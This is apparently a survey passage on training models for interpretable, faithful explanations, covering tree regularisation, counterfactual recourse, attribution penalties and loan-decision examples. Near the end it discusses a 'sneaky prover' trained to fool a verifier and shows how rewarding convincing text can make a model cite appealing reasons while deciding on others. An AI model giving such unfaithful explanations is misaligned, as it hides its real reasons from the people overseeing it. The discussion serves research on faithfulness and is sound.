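A local rule has to be recomputed for each applicant. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) instead trains a network so that one small decision tree can approximate it on all inputs. A person can then follow a case through the tree by hand, answering a yes-or-no question at each branch.

Tree regularisation fits a decision tree to the network's predictions, then measures the average number of nodes a training example passes through. Suppose a tree first tests whether an applicant's debt is below €8,000, which settles 60 applicants out of 100, and the other 40 need one more test. The average path length is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Training adds λ times this length to the prediction loss.

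Fitting a tree is not differentiable, so Wu and colleagues use a second, smaller network that takes all the weights $W$ of the first as its input and estimates the path length. It learns by minimising

$$\sum_{j} \big(\Omega(W_j) - \hat{\Omega}(W_j)\big)^2$$

plus a small penalty on its own weights. Here $\Omega(W_j)$ is the true path length for a set of weights $W_j$, and $\hat{\Omega}(W_j)$ is the estimate. The examples come from recent rounds of training, supplemented with random weights and fresh training runs because there are few examples at first. The optimiser then follows the gradient of the estimate. When the researchers updated the second network only every 25 passes through the data, training took about 4 per cent longer than with an ordinary penalty on the weights.

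The table shows how much this improved on ordinary weight penalties at the same path length. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows how often the tree and the network agreed on test cases.

| Prediction task | Average path length | Gain in AUC | Agreement between tree and network |
|---|---|---|---|
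| Outcomes of sepsis in intensive care | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 | 81–93% |
| Low blood-cell count in HIV patients | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 | 84% |
| HIV patients not keeping to treatment | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 | 90% |
| Speech sounds | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 | 85% |

These gains apply to networks that a short tree can imitate. A developer who doesn't need a short tree may get better predictions with a weaker penalty. The regularised networks usually predicted better than decision trees trained directly on the data.

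These disagreements matter to anyone who acts on the tree. When predicting deaths in hospital, the tree and the network disagreed on 19 per cent of patients. If a bank used such a tree to advise applicants, some would meet the tree's conditions for approval and still be rejected by the network. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) keeps the tree's accuracy setting fixed during training, which forces the tree to match the network closely, but some disagreement will normally remain. Tree regularisation can also make linear explanations worse. Plumb and colleagues point out that small trees are hard for LIME to explain, presumably because their predictions jump at each split.

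The evidence from users consists of comments by clinicians. An expert on sepsis found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it relied on measures of breathing. He was puzzled that the tree for mortality gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk of death. Seeing this let him question the model, which is useful, but the paper reports no controlled comparison of how well people worked with and without the trees.

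### Whether realistic counterfactuals help people learn

Many methods that change a model's training assume that plausible counterfactuals help people more than the closest ones do. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) expected this too, and tested it with an online game in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*. Players fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree calculated how much the pack grew or shrank. One plant made the pack grow, but only in certain combinations with two others, which players had to discover over 12 rounds.

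After every second round, the game showed players what they could have fed the aliens for a better result. It randomly assigned each player to see either the closest counterfactual or a plausible one, meaning the closest among the tree's training examples. Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people and excluded 26 for inattentive or careless play, leaving 40 in the first group and 34 in the second.

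Players who saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs, by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 (p = 0.012) and 1.10 in round 12 (p < 0.001). The difference between the groups was not significant when averaged over the whole game. The groups also did not differ in how quickly they decided or how helpful they found the feedback. When asked which of the five plants mattered, players who saw the closest counterfactuals classified an average of 2.9 correctly, which was no better than guessing. The other group averaged 3.2, which was better than guessing. The closest counterfactuals may have helped people play without helping them understand the rules.

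Kuhl and colleagues suggest that small changes feel more natural and are easier to take in. That would be a problem for counterfactual training, which made the required changes larger on several datasets. But the game is a poor test of realism. The full dataset contained every combination of leaves, and the researchers drew a random sample from it so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. A combination was therefore "implausible" only because the sample missed it. Loan data lack some combinations because they are rare in real life, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years of credit history.

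The scoring may also have exaggerated the late difference, because each round multiplied the previous pack size and a few good choices could compound. The result is a reason not to assume that plausibility helps people learn how a model works. It provides little evidence about whether plausible advice is easier to carry out because, as Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge, players could make any change they liked, and changing one plant did not affect another.

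### What people find feasible and satisfying

In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) had 206 people rate 30 counterfactual scenarios, which the researchers wrote based on the output of existing search methods. They excluded 10 of the raters. Some scenarios recommended a change of age or a lower level of education, and others recommended a pay rise of €1,000 or €10,000. On a scale from 1 to 6, the scenarios' average feasibility ratings ranged from 1.34 to 5.11, and overall satisfaction averaged 3.02.

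Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed these ratings further in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* to find which qualities best predicted satisfaction. The strongest predictors were feasibility and trust, defined as the belief that the changes would bring about the desired outcome. The other qualities alone explained 58 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. Satisfied participants tended to think the level of detail was about right, so people do not always prefer the shortest explanation.

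These results support training for actionable counterfactuals, but every participant rated each scenario on all the qualities together, so someone who liked a scenario may have rated it higher on everything. Most of the ratings were closely correlated, which is consistent with this. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to understanding. The same paper cites one study in which counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions of a system's behaviour, and another in which counterfactuals improved understanding without reliably raising trust.

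If feasibility and realism matter to people, the scores that researchers compute should reflect people's judgements. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) found little sign that they do. They had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared the ratings with seven standard metrics, including cost and the distance to the nearest training examples, a common measure of plausibility. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining the metrics did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings.

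With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. All the counterfactuals came from a single search method that favours realistic results, so they may have been too alike for the metrics to separate them. Even so, counterfactual training reduced average distance by a tenth on several tabular datasets, and that reduction does not by itself show an improvement that applicants would notice.

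### Tests on people who have to act

In the experiments described earlier on the recourse loss, recourse-trained trees, counterfactual training and CounterNet, a program applied each recommended change in full and checked the model's new prediction. None of these experiments gave people advice and tracked what they did with it. ExpO's study comes closest, because its participants acted on explanations from a model trained to be easier to explain. But ExpO does not train for recourse, and its participants changed numbers on a screen.

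A program also cannot detect when someone is unable to follow its advice. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) argues that general rules about which features can change do not guarantee that a particular person can follow the advice. For example, an applicant who cares for a relative may be unable to work longer hours, even though the developer has marked working hours as actionable.

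If developers don't follow real applicants, they could at least ask people whether they could use the advice. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) offers a questionnaire for this. Ratings from the questionnaire agreed with the choices of a separate group of participants, who compared explanations in pairs. Using it on advice from a recourse-trained model and its baseline would be an easy first test, although people may misjudge what they will manage to do.

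## Training explanations to agree with human reasons

ExpO makes a model easier to explain, but it does not control which features appear in the explanation. A loan officer may know that some features are misleading. Suppose one branch of the bank happened to serve unusually reliable borrowers in the years the training data cover. The classifier learns to favour applications from that branch, although where someone applies does not affect whether they will repay. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut because it predicts correctly in the training data but fails elsewhere. The officer could mark the branch as irrelevant, and training could then penalise the classifier for relying on it.

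Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the best-known penalty of this kind. (The recourse loss is the work of a different Ross.)

### Penalising gradients on irrelevant features

Their loss is

$$\sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_\theta \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

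where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $n$. The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, and the last is a common penalty on large weights. In the middle term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked feature $d$ as irrelevant for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the input gradient, which measures how much a small change in the feature would change the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. Training lowers the model's sensitivity to the marked features and leaves it free to use the others. The regulariser of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues contains a very similar penalty, applied to features a person cannot act on.

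Ross and colleagues penalise irrelevant features instead of rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant feature should be. That gradient may rightly be close to zero far from the decision boundary.

With two classes, the penalty is weak for borderline applicants because the derivative contains the factor $1 - 2p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of approving the applicant. Suppose a logistic regression gives the branch a weight of 0.5. Before multiplication by λ, the penalty is (0.5 × −0.8)² = 0.16 at $p = 0.9$, but only 0.01 at $p = 0.6$ and zero at $p = 0.5$. This hardly matters in a logistic regression, where all applicants share the same weight. But a neural network could stay sensitive to the branch near $p = 0.5$, where the branch is most likely to change the decision.

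Developers usually choose the penalty weight, λ, by testing accuracy on held-out data, but this fails if those data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the prediction loss and the explanation term are about equal. In most of their experiments, this meant a λ of 1,000. Changing λ by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger λ the model did no better than guessing.

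### Tests with planted shortcuts

The main experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a random corner of every image. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network had a test accuracy of 96 per cent on ordinary digits. When they trained it on the altered images, its accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent in training but fell to 55 per cent in testing. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits.

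A second test combined tabular data on flowers and breast cancer, so that both sets of measurements could predict the class. The network was right 92 per cent of the time, but 81 per cent once the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. After training with those measurements marked as irrelevant, it was equally accurate with and without them.

The penalty may need few annotations, which take work to produce. On a set of artificial images that two different rules could classify, marking about 1,000 examples, or 5 per cent of the data, made the network switch from one rule to the other. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some of them. Ross and colleagues also describe a procedure that needs no annotations at first. It trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another model and repeats. An expert then chooses among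 the models. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already recovered normal accuracy.

These tests show that the penalty can remove a known shortcut, but not that the model then learns the right reason. Ross and colleagues open with a model that had learned that asthma lowers pneumonia patients' risk of returning to hospital. Asthma actually raises the danger, but the hospital had given patients with asthma better care. If a doctor marked asthma as irrelevant, the model would stop treating it as a good sign but would not learn to treat it as a warning.

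If the branch is irrelevant for every applicant, the bank has a simpler remedy, which is to delete it from the data. The penalty is more useful when relevance varies between examples, as with a square that moves between corners, or when the annotations may be wrong and deleting a feature would lose information. That is probably why most of the research uses images and text.

### Penalties on other attributions

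Later methods keep the same kind of loss but replace the input gradient with other feature attributions. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses contextual decomposition, which splits a model's output into the part due to a chosen group of features and the rest, so the loss can penalise groups and interactions as well as single features. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) uses expected gradients, a form of integrated gradients that averages over many reference inputs. A person can state how attributions should relate to one another instead of naming irrelevant features. For instance, encouraging neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions made a network more resistant to noise on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, but reduced its accuracy from 93 to 85 per cent.

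The choice of attribution method can affect how well a penalty works. Rieger and colleagues trained a network to recognise skin cancer in a dataset where about half of the harmless cases, and none of the cancers, showed a coloured patch. On test images without patches, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.87. Penalising reliance on the patches, as measured by contextual decomposition, raised the AUC to 0.89, while the gradient penalty lowered it to 0.75. The comparison is not quite fair to the gradient penalty, because limited memory forced the researchers to use small batches and prevented a wider search for good settings. Leaving out the training images with patches is much simpler and gave an AUC of 0.88, only 0.01 below the contextual decomposition penalty.

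Rieger and colleagues also tested their method on Compas, a dataset of criminal defendants. They measured how often a network recommended prison for people who did not reoffend. Under ordinary training, the rate was 0.47 for black defendants and 0.22 for white defendants. Hiding race from the network changed these rates only to 0.44 and 0.23, because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. They then trained the network to give race *more* importance, so that it could learn how the meaning of other features depends on race. The rates fell to 0.39 and 0.20, and accuracy rose slightly, from 67.8 to 68.8 per cent. Many people would have marked race as irrelevant, which would probably have been the wrong instruction here, though the differences are modest for an average of five runs.

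### Whether the gains come from the human reasons

A penalty on explanations restricts a model in many ways, so some of the benefit might come from restriction in general rather than from agreement with human reasons. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this by replacing the human reasons with useless ones. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a written question about an image, but models often guess from the question alone. If most "how many" questions in the training data have the answer "two", a model can do well by answering "two" without using the image. The benchmark VQA-CPv2 exposes such guessing because the common answers differ between its training and test data.

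Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved results on this benchmark by about 8 to 10 percentage points. Both use human cues, which are records of the image regions that people consider relevant. HINT trains the model's gradients to rank the regions as people do. SCR penalises the model when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one. Shrestha and colleagues trained both methods with the human cues, with the cues reversed so that irrelevant regions counted as important, and with random cues. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The model without cues scored 40.1.

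| Cues used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed throughout | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn in every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between the cues were not statistically significant and were too small to matter. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by making the model fit the training data less closely, so that it relies less on which answers are common there. Two other results support this conclusion. Training accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent to between 69.6 and 75.9 per cent. On VQAv2, a related benchmark where the common answers stay the same, HINT and SCR with human cues lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent.

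They then tried to get the same gain without cues by instead adding a term that pushes the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this term to a fixed 1 per cent of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9 per cent.

The human cues had some effect on the explanations, as models trained with them were better than the other versions at basing correct answers on relevant regions. But the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30 per cent of HINT's correct answers and 20 per cent of SCR's.

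*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) attributes the weak effect of human cues partly to their poor quality. When researchers match cues to objects by position in the image, an average of 5.4 objects per question count as relevant, compared with 2.6 when they match by meaning. More than half of the objects marked by position are therefore irrelevant. Some test questions also concern objects that are missing from the information the model receives, so training cannot make it answer them for the right reason. These problems could explain why human cues did no better than random ones, but not why random cues helped so much.

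Another explanation is that the shortcut in VQA-CPv2 is in the wording of the questions, while the cues are about the images. In the experiments with grey squares and coloured patches, people marked the shortcut itself. Human reasons should help more when they identify what the model is doing wrong. Any study that claims a benefit from human reasons should still include a version with random annotations, but few do.

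### Training on altered inputs instead

If a feature is irrelevant, changing it should not change the prediction. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, train for this directly:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \leq \kappa} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big)\Big]$$

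The mask $m_n$ is 1 for the irrelevant features of example $n$ and 0 for the rest, so $\epsilon \odot m_n$ changes only irrelevant features, each by at most $\kappa$. This is adversarial training restricted to the features a person has marked as irrelevant, such as the branch in the loan example.

The gradient penalty controls the model's slope only at the training examples. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with two features, one of them irrelevant. The model's decision boundary is insensitive to the irrelevant feature at every training example but bends between examples. The penalty then works only with strong general smoothing, which also weakens the influence of the relevant features. Training on altered inputs gave nearly straight boundaries without smoothing.

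Altering inputs has its own weakness when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features each predict the right answer exactly, and one relevant feature predicts it with some noise. Heo and colleagues prove that a linear model trained on randomly altered inputs gives the relevant feature a weight of $K/(K+D)$, where $1/K$ is the variance of the noise. With $K = 1$, the weight is 0.5 if there is one irrelevant feature and 0.01 if there are 99. The random alterations average out across the irrelevant features, so together those features still predict the answer reliably. Heo and colleagues therefore also combined the two methods.

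The table shows accuracy in per cent on the group of test cases where each model did worst, averaged over three runs. In the leaf task, models must recognise diseased leaves but can use the background as a shortcut. The altered inputs come from an attack that searches for the most damaging change.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Altered inputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a decoy image | 10.5 | 46.2 | 51.4 | 95.8 |
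| Leaves | 54.8 | 68.2 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| Skin cancer | 55.9 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 67.5 |

Altering the inputs did better than the gradient penalty on all three, and combining the two did far better on the digits, where half of each image was irrelevant. The leaf result is partly due to the test, because the researchers replaced every background with a uniform colour, so any model that ignored backgrounds would do well.

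On the skin-cancer images, such training improved accuracy on harmless cases without a patch but reduced it on cancers. Accuracy on those harmless cases rose from 55.9 per cent under ordinary training to 67.1 per cent with the gradient penalty and 69.6 per cent with both methods, while accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6 per cent to 63.2 and 70.4 per cent respectively. Because the ordinary model relied on patches, it readily classified images without one as cancer, which caught more cancers but also produced many false alarms. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which worst-group accuracy does not measure.

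Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, bring the two ideas together in a single term:

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert \leq \epsilon} \big\lVert m_n \odot \nabla_x f_\theta(x_n + m_n \odot \xi) \big\rVert$$

This penalises the largest gradient on irrelevant features anywhere near the example, not just at the example itself. Since nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by random sampling, an attack, or a calculation that gives an upper bound. With the upper bound, worst-group accuracy was 94.7 per cent on digits with a planted shortcut, compared with 88.1 per cent for the combined method of Heo and colleagues, and 82.3 per cent on leaves, compared with 76.0. On skin cancer, the upper bound reached 71.5 per cent against 70.9, a difference within the variation between runs, while random sampling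 reached 78.2.

Annotating a fifth of the training examples was enough to remove the shortcuts. Ghitu and colleagues also found that the quality of the annotations mattered more than their number. This is evidence that the content of the human reasons matters in these tasks, in contrast to the result for visual question answering.

### Newer tests of behaviour and explanations

Recent work suggests that human annotations may help less when nobody has planted a shortcut. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained text classifiers to attend to the words people had marked as reasons. Highly informative reasons were not likely to help the classifier answer correctly. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) examines several penalties, including the standard ones on large weights, and finds that they often suppress useful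 causal features along with the shortcuts.

Dembinsky and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of what such training changes. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to recognise the clothing. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole image, and it matched the correct class in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the training images. The human reason was the outline of the garment. The researchers compared two ways of using it:

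- attribution penalties, which train the model's gradients to stay inside the outline or to match it;
- altered training data, which show the model the garment alone, or train it to be unsure when the garment is missing.

Attribution penalties increased the share of attribution inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average. When the shortcut no longer matched the class, the penalties improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, while training on the garment alone improved it by up to 4.8 points but changed the explanations less. The gains were clearest for squares and backgrounds, which disappear when only the garment is kept, and weaker for the tint, which also covers the garment.

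Dembinsky and colleagues tested what the networks relied on by showing them images containing only the garment or only the shortcut. Training on the garment alone most reliably shifted the networks towards the garment, again mostly for squares and backgrounds. Attribution penalties had smaller and less consistent effects. All these figures somewhat overstate the methods' benefits, because the researchers chose the penalty weight that gave the best accuracy on test images without the shortcut, and a developer may not have such images.

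Agreement with human reasons also did not guarantee faithfulness. The researchers measured faithfulness by altering the features that an explanation ranked highest and checking whether the prediction changed. When backgrounds matched the class in 95 per cent of training images, training on the garment alone made the network more accurate and less reliant on the background, but all six explanation methods became less faithful by this measure. Conversely, an explanation that points at the coloured square may be perfectly faithful to a network that relies on the square. Someone judging it by agreement with human reasons would reject it, even though it correctly reveals the fault. Other research has found that explanations can be made to look right without changing how the model behaves.

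A bank should test its model's decisions as well as its explanations. If the branch is supposed to be irrelevant, the bank can change the branch on a sample of applications and count how many decisions change. This test needs no attribution method and measures what the loan officer cares about.

### Judging written explanations by what they predict

A language model can explain its answers in sentences, so there may be no list of features to mark. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes testing whether such an explanation is informative by its counterfactual simulatability, meaning whether a reader can use the explanation of one answer to predict the model's answers to altered questions. A "counterfactual" here is any altered question, even one that leaves the answer unchanged.

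The model receives an input $x$, gives an output $o_x$ and explains it with a text $e_x$. From the explanation, the reader forms a mental model $h_{e_x}$ of how the model works. For an altered input $x'$, $h_{e_x}(x')$ is the answer the reader expects, or a blank if the explanation gives no basis for one. A good explanation is precise, meaning the reader's expectations match the model's real answers, and general, meaning it tells the reader about inputs other than the original.

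Suppose a language model rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant's debt is more than half of her yearly income. A reader then sees ten altered applications. Six differ in debt or income, and the reader predicts a decision for each. The other four differ only in employment history, which the explanation doesn't cover, so the reader makes no prediction for them. If the model's decisions match four of the six predictions, the explanation has a precision of 67 per cent. Generality matters too, because an explanation that applied only to an identical application could be perfectly precise but would be useless.

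High precision can still come from readers guessing well on their own. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests in two phases whether people predict a model's answers better once they have its explanation. If readers of the loan explanation were right 60 per cent of the time without it and 67 per cent with it, only the gain of seven percentage points would be attributed to the explanation. The experiments use both people and language models as judges, and compare several ways of altering the questions.

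A developer could turn this test into an explanation term by rewarding a model for explanations that let a judge predict its answers. This reward depends on what the model does, unlike a score for how convincing the text is. The model could increase the reward by describing its behaviour more accurately or by behaving more consistently with what it writes, and either would help an applicant. But the result would depend on the altered questions. Suppose the model decides by postcode, and people in some postcodes tend to have more debt. If the altered applications change both together, a judge could predict the decisions well from an explanation that mentions only debt. The developer would need to include applications that change one without the other.

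### Training a model to describe its own computations

Another approach is to measure what happens inside a model and train it to report the results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took the correct descriptions from existing interpretability techniques, which analyse a network's internal workings. They trained language models to describe three things in ordinary language:

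- what information an internal feature of the model represents;
- how the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, affect one another;
- how particular words in the input influence the output.

Training could reward a model for correctly describing which words influenced its decision. Suppose a model rejects a written loan application that mentions the bank branch. A program deletes the mention and runs the model again. If the decision changes, the branch affected it, and the model is rewarded for saying so. It is not rewarded for naming debt just because a person would find debt a better reason.

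With only tens of thousands of training examples, the models could also describe, to some extent, cases they had not seen in training. Li and colleagues found that training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. They attribute part of the success to a model's privileged access to its own internals. If so, a bank that wanted an account of its language model's decisions would do better to train that model to explain itself than to ask a stronger one.

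Training a model to describe its own behaviour and internal workings accurately is more promising than training it to agree with human reasons, because the training signal comes from the model itself. But the descriptions can only be as accurate as the techniques that supply the correct answers, and an accurate description of how one word influenced a decision may not explain the whole decision. Training also changes the model's weights, so developers should repeat the measurements afterwards to confirm that the descriptions are still accurate.

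### Training for solutions that are easy to check

In an earlier experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions that others could check, a property they call legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained the models through a repeated game. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that fool it. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, which makes it harder to fool in the next round.

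During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier more resistant to deception. As training progressed, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The second result is a concern because a model that learns from such training what makes an argument acceptable can also use that skill to support a wrong answer.

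Training only for correct answers tends to make solutions harder to follow. Kirchner and colleagues set out to reduce this problem with a reward that depends on the small verifier's score as well as correctness, so a correct solution that is too difficult for the verifier receives a lower reward. A model trained this way can therefore be expected to solve fewer problems than one rewarded only for correct answers, even though its accuracy rises during training.

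An explanation can also be legible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. A reader who can verify every step of a clear proof can confirm that the result is right, however the model found it. But a rejected applicant wants to know why the model rejected her, and she cannot work that out from a well-argued letter.

### Why rewarding convincing text can reduce faithfulness

A feature attribution is computed from the model's weights, so a penalty on it at least acts on the same calculation that produces the decision. A written explanation is a separate output, so training can change the text without changing the decision.

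Suppose a language model rejects a loan applicant because of her postcode. Raters give the explanation "your postcode" 2 points out of 10 and "your debt" 9. If the reward adds these points to a score for predicting repayment, the model gains 7 points by citing debt while still using the postcode. It could also gain them by basing the decision on debt instead, but that might lower its prediction score, whereas changing only the explanation would not. The raters cannot correct the problem, because they see the application, the decision and the explanation, but not the cause of the decision.

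The reward therefore works against faithfulness whenever the true reason is less appealing than another that fits the case. A faithful explanation would be most useful in these cases, since they include unlawful reasons and plain errors. The mention of the postcode would have alerted the bank before training, but now the bank has the same faulty model and less evidence of the fault. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example of where this can lead, a judge receives a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

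The same concern applies to a chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that its automated graders do not have access to the chain of thought. They therefore cannot reward reasoning for looking good, which removes the direct pressure to write acceptable reasons instead of the real ones. Some indirect pressure may remain, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, and habits it learns for one may carry over to the other. Developers also cannot use these graders to correct bad reasoning, but people who later read the chain of thought to find out why a model acted as it did are more likely to learn something true.

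## Accuracy on test data and after people act on the explanation

An explanation term can make a bank's classifier less accurate than the baseline model on held-out applications. The classifier may also make more mistakes later, when applicants have acted on its explanations and reapply with changed records. Most papers on training for better explanations report only the accuracy on held-out data.

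### Why the cost can be small

On the training data, the direction of the effect is certain. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights with the lowest prediction loss, and $\theta_\lambda$ the weights that minimise $L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{exp}}$. No weights have a lower prediction loss than $\theta_0$, so adding the explanation term can only raise the best attainable prediction loss or leave it unchanged. There is also a limit on the rise. The combined loss at $\theta_\lambda$ is no higher than at $\theta_0$, and rearranging that inequality gives

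$$0 \;\leq\; L_{\text{pred}}(\theta_\lambda) - L_{\text{pred}}(\theta_0) \;\leq\; \lambda\big[L_{\text{exp}}(\theta_0) - L_{\text{exp}}(\theta_\lambda)\big]$$

With λ = 0.5, improving the explanation term by 0.1 raises the prediction loss by at most 0.05. This limit assumes that the optimiser finds the best weights, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. It applies to the loss, not to the share of correct decisions.

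Accuracy on test data can still improve, because ordinary training also fits noise in the training sample. Suppose a feature's true weight is 1, and estimates from small samples vary around it with a variance of 1. The unchanged estimate has an expected squared error of 1. If an explanation term halves the estimate, the error falls to 0.5, with 0.25 from the estimate being too low on average and 0.25 from the remaining variance. With a larger sample and a variance of 0.1, halving the estimate raises the error from 0.1 to 0.275. An explanation term is therefore more likely to improve predictions when data are scarce.

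Accuracy can also drop by almost nothing when many different models predict about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a small margin of the best. If the set is large, training with an explanation term can find a model in it with better explanations.

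Even when a single model predicts best, training can improve its explanations slightly with little increase in prediction loss. If training moves the weights a distance $s$ away from $\theta_0$, the prediction loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}hs^2$, where $h$ is its curvature in that direction, while the explanation term falls by about $gs$, where $g$ is its slope. With $h$ and $g$ both equal to 1, a move of 0.1 raises the prediction loss by 0.005 and lowers the explanation term by 0.1, whereas a move of 1 raises the loss by 0.5 and lowers the term by 1. This is why halving the weight on the immutable feature in the earlier two-feature example reduced accuracy so little.

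The curvature is close to zero when two features carry nearly the same information. Suppose a bank records each applicant's debt today and a year ago, and the two amounts seldom differ much. A classifier can put its weight on either and be about equally accurate. But an applicant can reduce only today's debt, so she has no recourse unless the classifier uses it.

In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) trained models on records of credit-card customers, adding terms that reward recourse and other benefits to applicants. Low weights on these terms improved the benefits greatly with little or no loss of accuracy, from which they conclude that several models can be highly accurate on these data. Ustun and colleagues had already seen this by accident, when recourse differed greatly between models with almost equal test error.

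### When robustness conflicts with accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. One strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the correct class, say, 95 per cent of the time. Many weak features are each very slightly correlated with the correct class.

Suppose there are 100 weak features, each with an average of 0.3 in the positive class and −0.3 in the negative class, and a variance of 1. Each feature alone predicts the class poorly, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can move that average from 0.3 to −0.3, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95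 per cent of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.6 cannot make +1 negative.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this conflict affects every classifier in their setting. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, a classifier with an accuracy of $1 - \delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on unaltered inputs can be at most 19 per cent accurate under attack.

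The argument applies to training terms that make a model's predictions less sensitive to small input changes, such as those in RATIO and counterfactual training. It does not apply directly to the recourse loss, which makes some decisions easier to change, or to ExpO, which makes the score more nearly linear. It also does not show that real credit data resemble the construction.

### Reported changes in accuracy

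The table compares each method with ordinary training unless it says otherwise.

| Method | Reported change in accuracy | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse loss (Ross and colleagues) | Down 1.4 to 10.2 points on four datasets | Thresholds chosen to maximise F1 |
| CERBO (Hossain and colleagues) | Down 0.9 points on FICO | Boosted trees, one limit on changes |
| RATIO (Augustin and colleagues) | Down 2.7 points | Small photographs |
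| Counterfactual training (Altmeyer and colleagues) | Down about 1 point at most on artificial data; little change on most real data; a substantial fall on GMSC | Real-data results appear only in a graph |
| Regulariser for robust recourse (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) | No change on three datasets; down by up to 3 per cent on two | Some features excluded as unactionable |
| Equal recourse between groups (Gupta and colleagues) | Down by up to 1 per cent, or about 7 per cent with reweighting | Mostly small samples |
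| CounterNet (Guo and colleagues) | Between 0.5 points down and 0.6 up on the main datasets | Explanation terms do not train the classifier |
| VCNet (Guyomard and colleagues) | At most 2 points below CounterNet | Comparison with another joint method |
| ExpO (Plumb and colleagues) | Up 0.4 points on medical data | Penalty weight chosen for the best predictions |
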